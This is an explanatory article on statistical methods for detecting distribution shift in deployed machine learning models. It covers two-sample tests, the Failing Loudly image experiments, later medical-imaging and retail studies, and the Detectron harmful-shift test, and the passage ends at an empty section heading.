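# Detecting distribution shift in machine learning: what tests, visual tools and human checks reveal

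## What distribution shift is and what a yes-or-no alarm says about it

Developers train a machine learning model on cases for which they already know the right answer, then apply it to new cases for which nobody knows the answer yet. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. The model keeps producing predictions with no error message, and some of them may now be wrong.

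Many organisations therefore run a monitoring program alongside the model that compares new data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ. The simplest monitors output only yes or no, which is called binary shift detection. How useful the alarm is depends on the kind of shift, the amount of data, and whether anyone knows the correct answers for the new cases.

### Three kinds of shift

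Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts and loan size as inputs and predicts a label, which is whether the applicant will repay or default. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes P for the source distribution, from which the training data come, and Q for the target distribution, from which the data in use come. Both are joint distributions, meaning that they give the frequency of every combination of inputs and label. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. The source data contain labels, but for a new applicant the lender sees the inputs at once and the label late or never.

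Suppose the lender sorts applicants into two income bands. In the source data, half the applicants are in the low band, and 20% of them default, compared with 5% in the high band. The table shows three ways the target data might differ.

| | Share of applicants with low income | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
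| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Label shift | 54% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, the lender may have begun to advertise in poorer districts. More loans fail, yet an applicant is no more likely to default than an identical applicant was before, so a model that had learned the two default rates correctly would still be correct. Tasche therefore calls this kind of shift rather benign in principle. In practice, a model has usually learned some regions of the data better than others, and its errors rise if the inputs move to a region where it had few examples.

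In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change while the inputs belonging to each label stay the same. Here a recession has doubled the share of defaulters, but 80% of defaulters still have low incomes, as do 46% of the people who repay. The default rate in each income band therefore rises, which changes the relation of label to input, so strictly speaking most label shifts are also concept shifts. The separate name is still useful because, with the inputs for each label unchanged, a lender who knows the new overall default rate can correct every predicted probability with one formula, which Tasche gives and credit-risk departments commonly use.

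In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, whether or not the inputs themselves change. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the two bands have swapped default rates. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. When asked which team Messi plays for, a language model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, because it was trained before the correct answer to that question changed.

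### How a two-sample test works

A monitor compares only samples, and two samples differ a little even when both come from the same distribution. A two-sample test is the usual way to tell these chance differences from a difference between the distributions.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that source and target data come from the same distribution. The test statistic is a single number that grows as the samples differ more, such as the difference between their average incomes. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The operator sets a significance level, often 0.05, before looking at the data, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it.

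That level is also the rate of false alarms. With a level of 0.05, a monitor that runs once a day raises about 18 alarms a year even if the distribution never shifts. If it tests six independent inputs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is about 26%. Lowering the level reduces these numbers but also reduces the test's power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when a shift has happened. Power depends on how large the shift is, how many cases the samples contain and whether the chosen statistic responds to that kind of change. For example, a test on average income has almost no power against a change that makes rich applicants richer and poor ones poorer by the same amount.

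The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids that particular weakness. For any income, say $30,000, one can count the share of applicants in each sample who earn that much or less. Doing this for every income gives two curves that climb from 0 to 1, the cumulative distributions F₁ and F₂, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If the curves are furthest apart at $30,000, with 40% of source applicants and 55% of target applicants at or below that income, then D is 0.15. With 100 applicants in each sample, a gap of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.21, and the monitor raises no alarm. With 1,000 in each, the same gap has a p-value of about three in ten billion. The statistic can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in average. But it handles only one quantity at a time, so a record with many inputs either needs many tests or must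 first be reduced to fewer numbers.

In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (American Statistical Association, 2016), Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value is also not evidence that nothing has changed, since a small sample may contain too little information to show the change.

### Significance and size

The two p-values for the same gap already suggest the trouble with reading an alarm as a measure of how much has changed. A test on averages makes the arithmetic plain. For two samples of n cases each, with the difference d between their means expressed in standard deviations, the test statistic is

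z = d / √(2/n)

and at the 0.05 level the alarm sounds when z exceeds 1.96 in either direction. Let incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. A large bank compares a million source applicants with a million target applicants and finds that average income has moved by $400, or 0.01 standard deviations. Then z is about 7.1, and the p-value is below two in a trillion. A small lender with 100 applicants in each sample observes a difference of $8,000, or 0.2 standard deviations, twenty times as large. Its z is about 1.4, the p-value about 0.16, and there is no alarm. If $8,000 is the true size of the change, the small lender's test has a power of roughly 29%, so it misses such a change about seven times in ten. With 400 applicants per sample the power would be about 81%.

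Wasserstein and Lazar write that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that a large effect can produce an unimpressive p-value if the sample is small.

In large systems, a shift can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three IBM models that forecast retail sales for individual products at individual shops. Their smallest data set had about 332,000 cases per sample, enough to make a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of 0.0033 significant. For the largest, with 13.5 million, the threshold was about 0.0005. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they reported was highly significant, but none was operationally meaningful. On one day in March 2022, the gap between the distribution of predicted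 sales and its training-time counterpart was 0.065, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁶, yet forecast errors stayed stable. Eck and colleagues acknowledge that performance hardly changed during the few weeks of data, so the study could not show whether a test would have warned of a real failure.

One remedy is to change the hypothesis. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes Amazon's commercial monitoring service, points out that with vast amounts of data it is enough to check whether the distance between two distributions exceeds some threshold ε. For customers with less data, the service estimates how likely the new data are to come from a distribution within ε of the old one. This deals with the million-case problem, but the operator must now choose ε. No statistical theory determines the right value for a lender's incomes, and a distance that is harmless in one application may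 be ruinous in another.

### A shift that leaves the inputs alone

A test on the inputs alone cannot detect a change in which label is correct for each input, no matter how much data it has. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether each loan applicant will repay. Then the correct label flips for half of all possible inputs, so that people who would have repaid now default, and vice versa, while the mix of incomes and debts among applicants stays the same. The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin when the two labels are equally common, but the test raises alarms no more often than before.

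Suppose a monitor computes a statistic T(X) from the inputs X. If X has the same distribution in the source and target data, then so does T(X), even if the labels have changed. This holds for any monitor that works without target labels, including one that tracks the model's predictions or confidence, because a fixed model computes both from the inputs.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this case on 1.37 million real loans issued between 2008 and 2018 through the American platform Lending Club, using a simple model trained on the first year. Solozobov left the inputs untouched but flipped the recorded outcome for 3% of the 2009 loans and for a growing share afterwards, reaching 25% from 2013 on. Four monitors tracked the inputs and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. The flips did not change any of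 the four readings at all in any year. Solozobov rightly presents this more as a check on the software than as a discovery, because monitors that don't use the labels can't respond to a change in the labels alone.

A more elaborate monitor has the same limitation. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues built one for pretrained models that classify rows of a table, and tested it on ten data sets after permuting the labels. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of shifted from unshifted batches. On nine of the ten data sets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value for unshifted data, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The exception was a forestry data set, where the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs as a side effect, and the monitor responded to that change.

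In the same experiment, the monitor did detect label shift on seven data sets, with scores of 0.92 or more, because a change in the mix of labels usually changes the mix of inputs too. It missed the shift on two data sets in which the inputs for different labels overlap heavily. The lending table has a mild version of this problem, since the default rate doubles but the share of low-income applicants rises only from 50% to 54%.

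Labels remove the obstacle, but they can take months to arrive. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows how labels help, using two artificial problems that combine the same two inputs differently to produce the outcome. Tests on the inputs find no difference. Models trained on the two sets of outcomes use the inputs differently, so comparing the models reveals the change, but training the second model requires the new outcomes. According to Solozobov, outcomes arrive after 12 to 36 months in lending and after 30 to 180 days in card fraud. The sales forecasters at IBM learned the true figures within a week, which is unusually fast.

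Even when labels are available, an ordinary two-sample test does not isolate concept shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard tests cannot directly compare how labels relate to inputs. It proposes testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing inputs and labels jointly. This narrows the possibilities, but a joint difference can still come from a change in the inputs alone.

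### The criticism of 2022

A yes-or-no alarm can go off for a trivial shift and miss a disastrous one. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) raise another problem in *GSCLIP*, which introduces a system for describing the difference between two image collections in words. They write that existing approaches mostly turn the monitoring of distribution shift into a "binary question: whether there is a significant shift or not". Even a correct answer leaves a person with little idea of what the shift is and no guidance on how to repair the data, such as which further training examples to collect first.

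Solozobov's loan data support this complaint. Besides giving four separate readings, the software combined the monitors' yes-or-no results into one severity grade. It graded the unaltered 2013 data "critical" because the loans had drifted far from the 2008 training data in five years. It gave the same grade to a version with heavy noise in the borrowers' incomes and debts, and to one with a quarter of the outcomes flipped. Solozobov never updated the 2008 model, so this was a stress test and doesn't reflect normal practice. Still, an operator who saw only the grade could not have told the three situations apart.

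Zhu and colleagues name four examples of the binary approach. Rabanser and colleagues (2019) apply statistical tests to learned summaries of images, and Feutry and colleagues (2019) offer a statistical method for detecting covariate shift. Schneider and colleagues (2020) built DataShiftExplorer, a tool for comparing data sets by eye. Ginart and colleagues (2022) built MLDemon, which decides when to ask a human expert for correct labels. James Zou co-wrote both the MLDemon paper and the criticism.

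The criticism has to be assessed separately for each of the four because they are very different. A significance test ends in a yes or a no, but a chart does not. An expert who supplies labels makes it possible to detect the flipped outcomes, which were undetectable without them.

### Five questions after an alarm

"What is the shift?" is itself several questions. Someone at the lender who receives an alarm on a Monday morning may want to know:

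1. Has anything changed at all, or is this chance?
2. What has changed: which inputs, in which direction, by how much?
3. Which cases are affected?
4. Does the change do harm, in the sense that the model's performance has dropped?
5. What caused it?

A two-sample test addresses the first of these and, when run on each input separately, partly addresses the second by identifying which input's distribution changed. Knowing which cases are affected also lets the lender handle them differently. If the change is confined to applicants from one region, the lender can send those applications to a human officer and keep using the model for the rest.

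Two shifts of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Suppose the lender's model misjudges every self-employed applicant, who make up 10% of the total, and is right about everyone else. If self-employed applicants replace some of the salaried ones and their share rises to 20%, the error rate doubles to 20%. If salaried applicants replace all the self-employed ones, the error rate drops to zero. Both shifts move a tenth of the applicants from one group to the other, so a measure of the distance between source and target data gives the same number for each. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as the target data contain no kind of case missing from the source data, the change in accuracy depends only on how the shift alters the weight of the cases the model gets wrong. Without labels, nobody knows for certain which cases those are.

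The cause often lies outside the data. A sudden fall in recorded income may mean that the lender has started to attract poorer customers, or that a software update has started storing monthly income in the yearly income field. Eck and colleagues mention a similar industrial case, in which a machine's sensors change their unit of output. Retraining the model may be sensible if the customers are new, but if the field is wrong, retraining would fit the model to the wrong values, and somebody has to repair the software instead.

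## Two-sample tests on learned features: the Failing Loudly experiments

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one quantity at a time, but a photograph consists of thousands of pixel values. In *Failing Loudly* (2018, presented at NeurIPS 2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton looked for the combination of data reduction and statistical test that detects a shift in images from the fewest examples. Zhu and colleagues criticised this and one other statistical method for giving only a yes or a no, but Rabanser and colleagues also tried to show people what had changed and to find out whether the change did harm, although they call both attempts preliminary.

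### Reduce, test, combine

A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 numbers, and a 32 by 32 pixel colour image is a list of 3,072. The pipeline reduces each image to a much shorter list, called a representation, and runs one or more two-sample tests on the representations of the source and target images. If it runs several tests, it combines their p-values into one decision.

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways to shorten the list. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the source images vary most and records where each image lies along the first 32 of them. Random projection records 32 random weighted sums of the pixels, which takes less computation. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image to 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The researchers used one trained autoencoder and one with random weights. They also tested the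 raw pixels to see whether reduction helped.

A representation of 32 numbers calls for 32 Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which at a level of 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm 81% of the time if they were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level α by the number of tests K, so that the monitor raises an alarm only if

smallest p-value < α / K

The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual tests' chances, which is K × α/K = α. This holds even if the tests depend on one another, as they do when two features of an image tend to rise together.

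The correction reduces the test's power. With 10,000 source images and 100 target images, a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level raises an alarm when the gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds about 0.14. After the correction, the gap must exceed about 0.17 with ten numbers per image and 0.23 with 784 raw pixels. Testing a short representation therefore loses less power, as long as the shift still shows up in it.

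A shift in the images may not change the distribution of their representations, because many different images share the same representation. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect that they are very rare when nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. They do not offer the pipeline as a defence against attackers. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also warns that a two-sample test can give different results on different representations of the same data.

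### Testing the model's own outputs

A classifier's output is already a short representation of its input. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the classifier outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, and predicts the digit with the highest probability. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used such outputs to detect and measure label shift. The approach is called black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs.

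Suppose, for example, that the model used by the lender in the previous section predicts default for 90% of the people who will default and 20% of those who will repay. With a default rate of 12.5%, it predicts default for 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 87.5%, or about 29% of applicants. If a label shift doubles the default rate to 25%, it predicts default for 37.5%. A test on the predictions can therefore detect a change in the labels before anyone has observed them.

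This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as it predicts default at different rates for the two groups. With more than two labels, the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true label, must be invertible. This guarantees that different label proportions lead to different proportions of predictions.

The guarantee covers only label shift, but Rabanser and colleagues also used the method on other shifts, in two versions. One version keeps only the predicted digit and compares the counts with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if both samples had the same mix. The other keeps all ten probabilities and runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. The probabilities carry more information than the predicted digit alone. If images of sevens are blurred, the classifier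 may still predict "7" every time while the probability it gives to that digit falls from 0.99 to 0.60.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Separate tests on each number cannot detect a change in how two numbers vary together if each of them keeps its own distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole representations instead. It uses a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two cases:

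κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance ‖x − y‖ between them grows. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases in the pooled data. For m source cases x and n target cases x′, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(m² − m) · Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n² − n) · Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a case with itself. In words, it is the average similarity between two source cases, plus the average similarity between two target cases, minus twice the average similarity between a source case and a target case. If both samples come from the same distribution, a source case is on average as similar to a target case as to another source case, and the result is close to 0.

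Suppose the source cases are the numbers 0 and 1 and the target cases are 2 and 3. The median distance is 1.5. The similarity within each pair is 0.51, the average similarity across the pairs is 0.16, and MMD² is 0.70. The monitor then runs a permutation test to get a p-value. It pools the cases, repeatedly splits them at random into a "source" and a "target" group, and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the real one. Four numbers can be split into a source pair and a target pair in six ways, and two of these give 0.70, so the p-value is one third. With only four cases it can't be lower, so the test can never raise an alarm, however far apart the two pairs are.

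With a suitable kernel, such as this one, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out. MMD on a model's internal features can therefore reveal a shift that does not alter the distribution of its output scores. In practice, the test loses power when the representation has many dimensions. It also compares every pair of cases, so ten times the data takes about a hundred times the computation. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 target images.

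### A classifier that separates old data from new

Rabanser and colleagues trained a domain classifier, a neural network that predicts whether an image came from the source or the target data set. They trained it on half of each data set and measured its accuracy on the other halves. If source and target data have the same distribution, the network can only guess, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 0.5. A binomial test turns the network's accuracy into a p-value.

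The method is weak on small samples, partly because the accuracy needed to indicate a shift rises as the number of held-out images falls. At the 0.05 level, about 51% is enough with 10,000 held-out images, but with 100 the network must classify 61 correctly, and with ten it must classify nine correctly after training on only a handful of images. The method also requires training a new network for each batch of target data, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call highly impractical for continuous monitoring.

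### What the simulated shifts revealed

The main experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories). The researchers left the source images unchanged and altered the target images in ten ways. They added random noise at three strengths, and rotated, moved and enlarged images by small, medium or large amounts. They also made tiny adversarial changes, which are calculated to mislead the classifier, removed images of one category (a "knock-out"), and combined some of these changes. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. Each test compared between 10 and 10,000 target images with source images at a significance level of 0.05, and the researchers repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

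The table gives the share of these shifts that the main methods detected. KS stands for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction.

| Representation and test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted category, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
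| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Black-box detection with the full probabilities was the best method overall. Its advantage was largest on samples of moderate size. At 50 images it detected 47% of the shifts, against 26% for the same tests on raw pixels, and at 10,000 images the difference shrank to seven percentage points. Using only the predictions, without the probabilities, detected fewer shifts at every sample size. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. An organisation that already runs a classifier can use black-box detection to monitor for shift without training anything new.

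The 79% average depends on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, because black-box detection found some almost immediately and others only rarely.

| Shift | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotations, moves and enlargements | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
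| Knock-out of one category | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| One category only, some images also distorted | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on about 30 runs, so the 10% for weak noise represents three alarms, and one or two of those could be false. Noise this weak changes a pixel by about one step on a scale of 256, and missing it may well do no harm. The knock-out result is more troubling, because a knock-out is a label shift, which Lipton and colleagues designed the method to detect. The test probably missed it because the change is small. In the mildest version, removing a tenth of the zeros lowers their share of the data from about 10% to about 9%.

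Shifts that affect fewer of the images are also harder to detect. With 100 target images, black-box detection flagged 64% of the shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers may work better when few images are affected.

### The turntable and the sixes

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as source data and the views from 180 to 355 degrees as target data. The tests detected a clear shift. When the researchers shuffled all the angles together and split the images at random, the tests detected no shift, so the method was responding to the angles. Yet the classifier was about as accurate on the new views as on the old ones, possibly because many objects look much the same from the front and the back. The tests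 were correct, since the two sets of images do differ, but an operator would have needed labels to see that the classifier still worked and that there was no reason to take it out of service.

The other case is MNIST itself. Machine learning researchers generally treat its official training and test sets as random samples from one distribution, but when Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on this split as a check, the tests indicated a shift.

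The p-value did not show why the two sets differed. The researchers looked at the test images that the domain classifier had most confidently assigned to the test set, and noticed that many were sixes. They averaged the sixes in each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference showed that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. In a separate pixel-by-pixel Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison of the two groups of sixes, the smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels.

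The researchers chose to test the sixes only after seeing that they looked unusual, but the result would still be significant if the threshold were divided by ten to account for the ten digits they could have picked. The difference is real but harmless, since the researchers' harm check found that the classifier read slanted and upright sixes equally well.

### Ranked examples and a few labels

The ranking that led to the sixes is a by-product of the domain classifier, which outputs the probability that an image comes from the target data. Sorting by this probability puts the most typical target images at the top and the most typical source images at the bottom. Rabanser and colleagues show people the top of the list only if the binomial test is significant, since otherwise the ranking would reflect noise.

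The methods that detect shifts best do not produce such a ranking, because they compare whole samples without classifying individual images as source or target. Failing Loudly reports an attempt to find the images whose removal would raise the p-value most, but describes the results as unremarkable. With 100 target images, black-box detection found 47% of the simulated shifts and the domain classifier found 21%, so many alarms would come without a reliable ranking of images.

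To check whether a shift is harmful, a person supplies the correct labels for the top-ranked target images. The operator compares these labels with the model's predictions and treats the shift as harmful if the model makes more mistakes than a limit the operator set in advance. Rabanser and colleagues needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were images, or 10 to 100 labels for a sample of 10,000. They acknowledge that having someone available to label the images correctly is a strong assumption.

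However, the top-ranked images are not a representative sample of the target data. Suppose 10% of the images have changed, and the model is right on 50% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, but a check that looks only at the changed images gives 50%. That figure shows how well the model handles the new kind of image, but it is misleading as an estimate of overall accuracy. The check also can't catch labels that change while the inputs stay the same, because people supply labels only after an alarm, and this kind of shift doesn't trigger one.

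For the sixes, these two steps answered much more than the "binary question" that Zhu and colleagues complain about. A person could see which images had changed and how, learn that the model still worked, and, had it failed, collect more upright sixes for training. But the software supplied only a sorted list, and the researchers themselves recognised the digit, thought of averaging the images and described the slant. A slanted six is also easy to see, whereas a ranked list of loan applications would be much harder to interpret, because the relevant difference may lie in a combination of columns that looks ordinary in each single record. Rabanser and colleagues report that the ranked examples helped to characterise the shift in all their experiments, but they were judging shifts that they had mostly created themselves. They did not ask anyone else to name a shift from the examples.

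### The method of Feutry and colleagues

The criticism fits the other statistical method better. Feutry, Duhamel and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset Shift Black-Box Monitoring*, also use only a classifier's output probabilities, but reduce them to a single number for each batch of images. They propose two such numbers. One measures how far the probabilities are from an even split between the labels, and the other is their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n probabilities. For three labels, a confident output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a geometric mean of about 0.05, compared with 0.33 for an even split. Both numbers track the model's confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when a batch departs from what is normal for the training data.

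Feutry and colleagues illustrated the method with a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, which they then gave CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles in batches of only nine images. They also tried the reverse. Both changes are drastic and much easier to detect than a slight rotation. The same four researchers wrote the short paper on covariate shift that Zhu and colleagues cite. A related abstract, *Detecting covariate shift with Black Box predictors*, reports accurate detection on several collections of natural images. Because the two numbers ignore which label receives the high probability, they can miss a change in the mix of labels. If all the zeros vanished from MNIST and the model was equally confident about every digit, neither number would change. Feutry and colleagues say they are checking whether the classifier still suits the data, which is not quite the same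 as checking for a shift. Their monitor provides no examples or description, so an operator learns only that the model's confidence is unusual.

### Larger images and longer tables

Later work has confirmed some of the 2018 results on harder data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) repeated the comparison with three classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It tested each method on windows (batches) of 10 to 1,000 images. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the output probabilities again did better overall than the other existing methods, particularly on large windows.

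Their own method did better still. It uses the model's confidence in each source image to set ten thresholds, each with a guaranteed minimum share of source images above it. For instance, about half of the source images might lie above one threshold and about 90% above another. If the share in a new window falls significantly short of these minimums, the monitor raises an alarm. On a scale from 50 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the method scored 95 with a standard classifier and windows of 50 images, against 87 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. With 1,000 images, both scored 100.

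The difference in speed is larger. The older tests use the full source data for every decision, while the new method stores only ten thresholds and their minimums. With a million source images, one decision took 97 seconds with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and about 0.5 milliseconds with the new method. However, the new method is no better at showing what has changed. It returns an alarm and a p-value, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues state that they are not concerned with characterising types of shift.

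In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the original experiments at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, leaving out black-box detection and the domain classifier. Their detection rates for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average. The published numbers for the tests they covered seem sound, but the same tests behaved very differently on company data.

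Pullu and colleagues added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction raised an alarm whether or not there had been a change. Some columns held identifier-like values, which always looked different because the researchers had drawn the source and target samples in different ways. Under the Bonferroni rule, one such column is enough to trigger an alarm. The original experiments could not have revealed this problem, because the ten probabilities from a digit classifier include nothing like an identifier.

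A version of MMD that avoids comparing every pair of rows did much better on this table. It converts each row into 200 numbers whose averages approximate the kernel calculation, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. With strong changes, it detected 80.4% of the altered stretches of data and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the unaltered ones. When the changes flipped fewer than 0.6% of the cases, it could not reliably tell altered from unaltered data. The limit of 1,000 images in 2018 therefore came from how MMD was computed, and the finding that separate tests do about as well as MMD does not hold for every kind of data.

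The basic pipeline is still in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares monitoring tools on satellite images by running Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD and other tests on features taken from just before a model's final layer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) compares a newer method with black-box detection, the domain classifier and a form of MMD that learns its kernel from the data.

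### A new scanner and a change in disease rates

The claim that black-box detection works for a broad range of shifts has held up least well. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) objected that existing detectors usually suit only one type of shift, and proposed combining several. Roschewitz and colleagues then tested the claim on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, varying the share of patients with a given diagnosis, the share of women, and the scanner or hospital the images came from.

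Tests on the model's outputs worked better than MMD on image features when the share of diagnoses changed, but MMD worked better when the patients or scanners changed. Output tests detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among the chest X-rays. With 250 mammography examinations, they detected 25% of the scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every set of features except those from an untrained network. A model trained to detect pneumonia responds to signs of pneumonia, so its outputs may hardly change when the images come from a different machine. Rotation and strong noise affect the outputs directly because they make a digit harder to read, which probably explains why black-box detection looked so versatile on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

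The choice of features mattered a great deal for MMD. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend features from networks trained without diagnostic labels, because a network trained for one diagnosis tends to discard information irrelevant to that diagnosis. This may also help explain why an earlier study of retina images by Koch and colleagues found MMD less accurate than black-box detection and domain classifiers.

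Roschewitz and colleagues combine the two kinds of test to identify the type of shift. After an alarm, their software estimates the new proportions of the diagnoses from the model's outputs, resamples the source images to match, and repeats the tests. If the image features no longer differ, the software attributes the alarm to label shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and label shift is also present if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

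This requires no new labels and gives a hospital some idea of what to do next. Recalibrating the model's probabilities is often enough after a label shift, but if the cause is a new scanner, the same correction can make them considerably worse. The software can detect that the images have changed, but a person still has to trace the change to the scanner.

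## Tests that ask whether a shift does harm: Detectron

Rabanser and colleagues needed labels to learn that the shift in the turntable photographs was harmless. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to detect harmful shifts without labels. Their method, Detectron, still gives a yes-or-no result, but it tests whether the model is likely to do worse on the new data rather than whether the data have changed. It is meant for covariate shift.

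### Training a classifier to contradict the model

Suppose the lender trained its model only on salaried applicants, and those who earned more than $30,000 repaid. These data fit the rule that everyone above $30,000 repays, and also the rule that everyone above $30,000 repays except the self-employed. The two rules give the same prediction for every applicant in the source data but different predictions for a self-employed applicant who earns $50,000. The source data can't show which rule is right, so they provide little support for the model's prediction for this applicant.

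Detectron searches for such rival rules. It trains a new classifier to give the correct labels for the source data while contradicting the deployed model on the new sample. For a source case, the classifier's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the usual −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label. For a new case, Detectron needs only the deployed model's prediction. If the model predicts label k out of C possible labels, the loss is

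−1/(C − 1) · Σ log q_c, summed over every label c except k

This loss is lowest when the classifier moves its probability away from k and spreads it over the other labels. With two labels, minimizing it amounts to training the classifier on the opposite of the model's prediction.

With n new cases, each carries a weight of 1/(n + 1), so all of them together count for less than one source case. The classifier is therefore unlikely to contradict the model on a new case if doing so would make it fit the source data less well. Because one classifier may not find every case it could contradict, Detectron trains several in turn, removing the new cases that each one contradicts before training the next.

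### Counting the disagreements

A flexible classifier can disagree with the model on a few cases even when the data haven't shifted. Detectron therefore repeats the whole procedure on held-out source data to measure how many disagreements are normal.

Suppose the lender has 50 new applicants. It draws 50 held-out source applicants, trains classifiers to contradict the model on them, counts the disagreements and repeats this 100 times. The count is six or lower in 96 of the runs and seven or eight in the other four, so setting the alarm for counts above six gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%. On the 50 new applicants, the classifiers contradict the model 15 times, and 13 of those applicants are self-employed. No calibration run reached 15, so the p-value is about 0.01 and the monitor raises an alarm.

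A second version of Detectron measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are about each case, then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare these values between source and new data. Because the test's p-value is computed from a few derived numbers, it may not have the intended false-alarm rate for the original question. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore calibrate by the same kind of repetition.

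### Detection with ten to fifty cases

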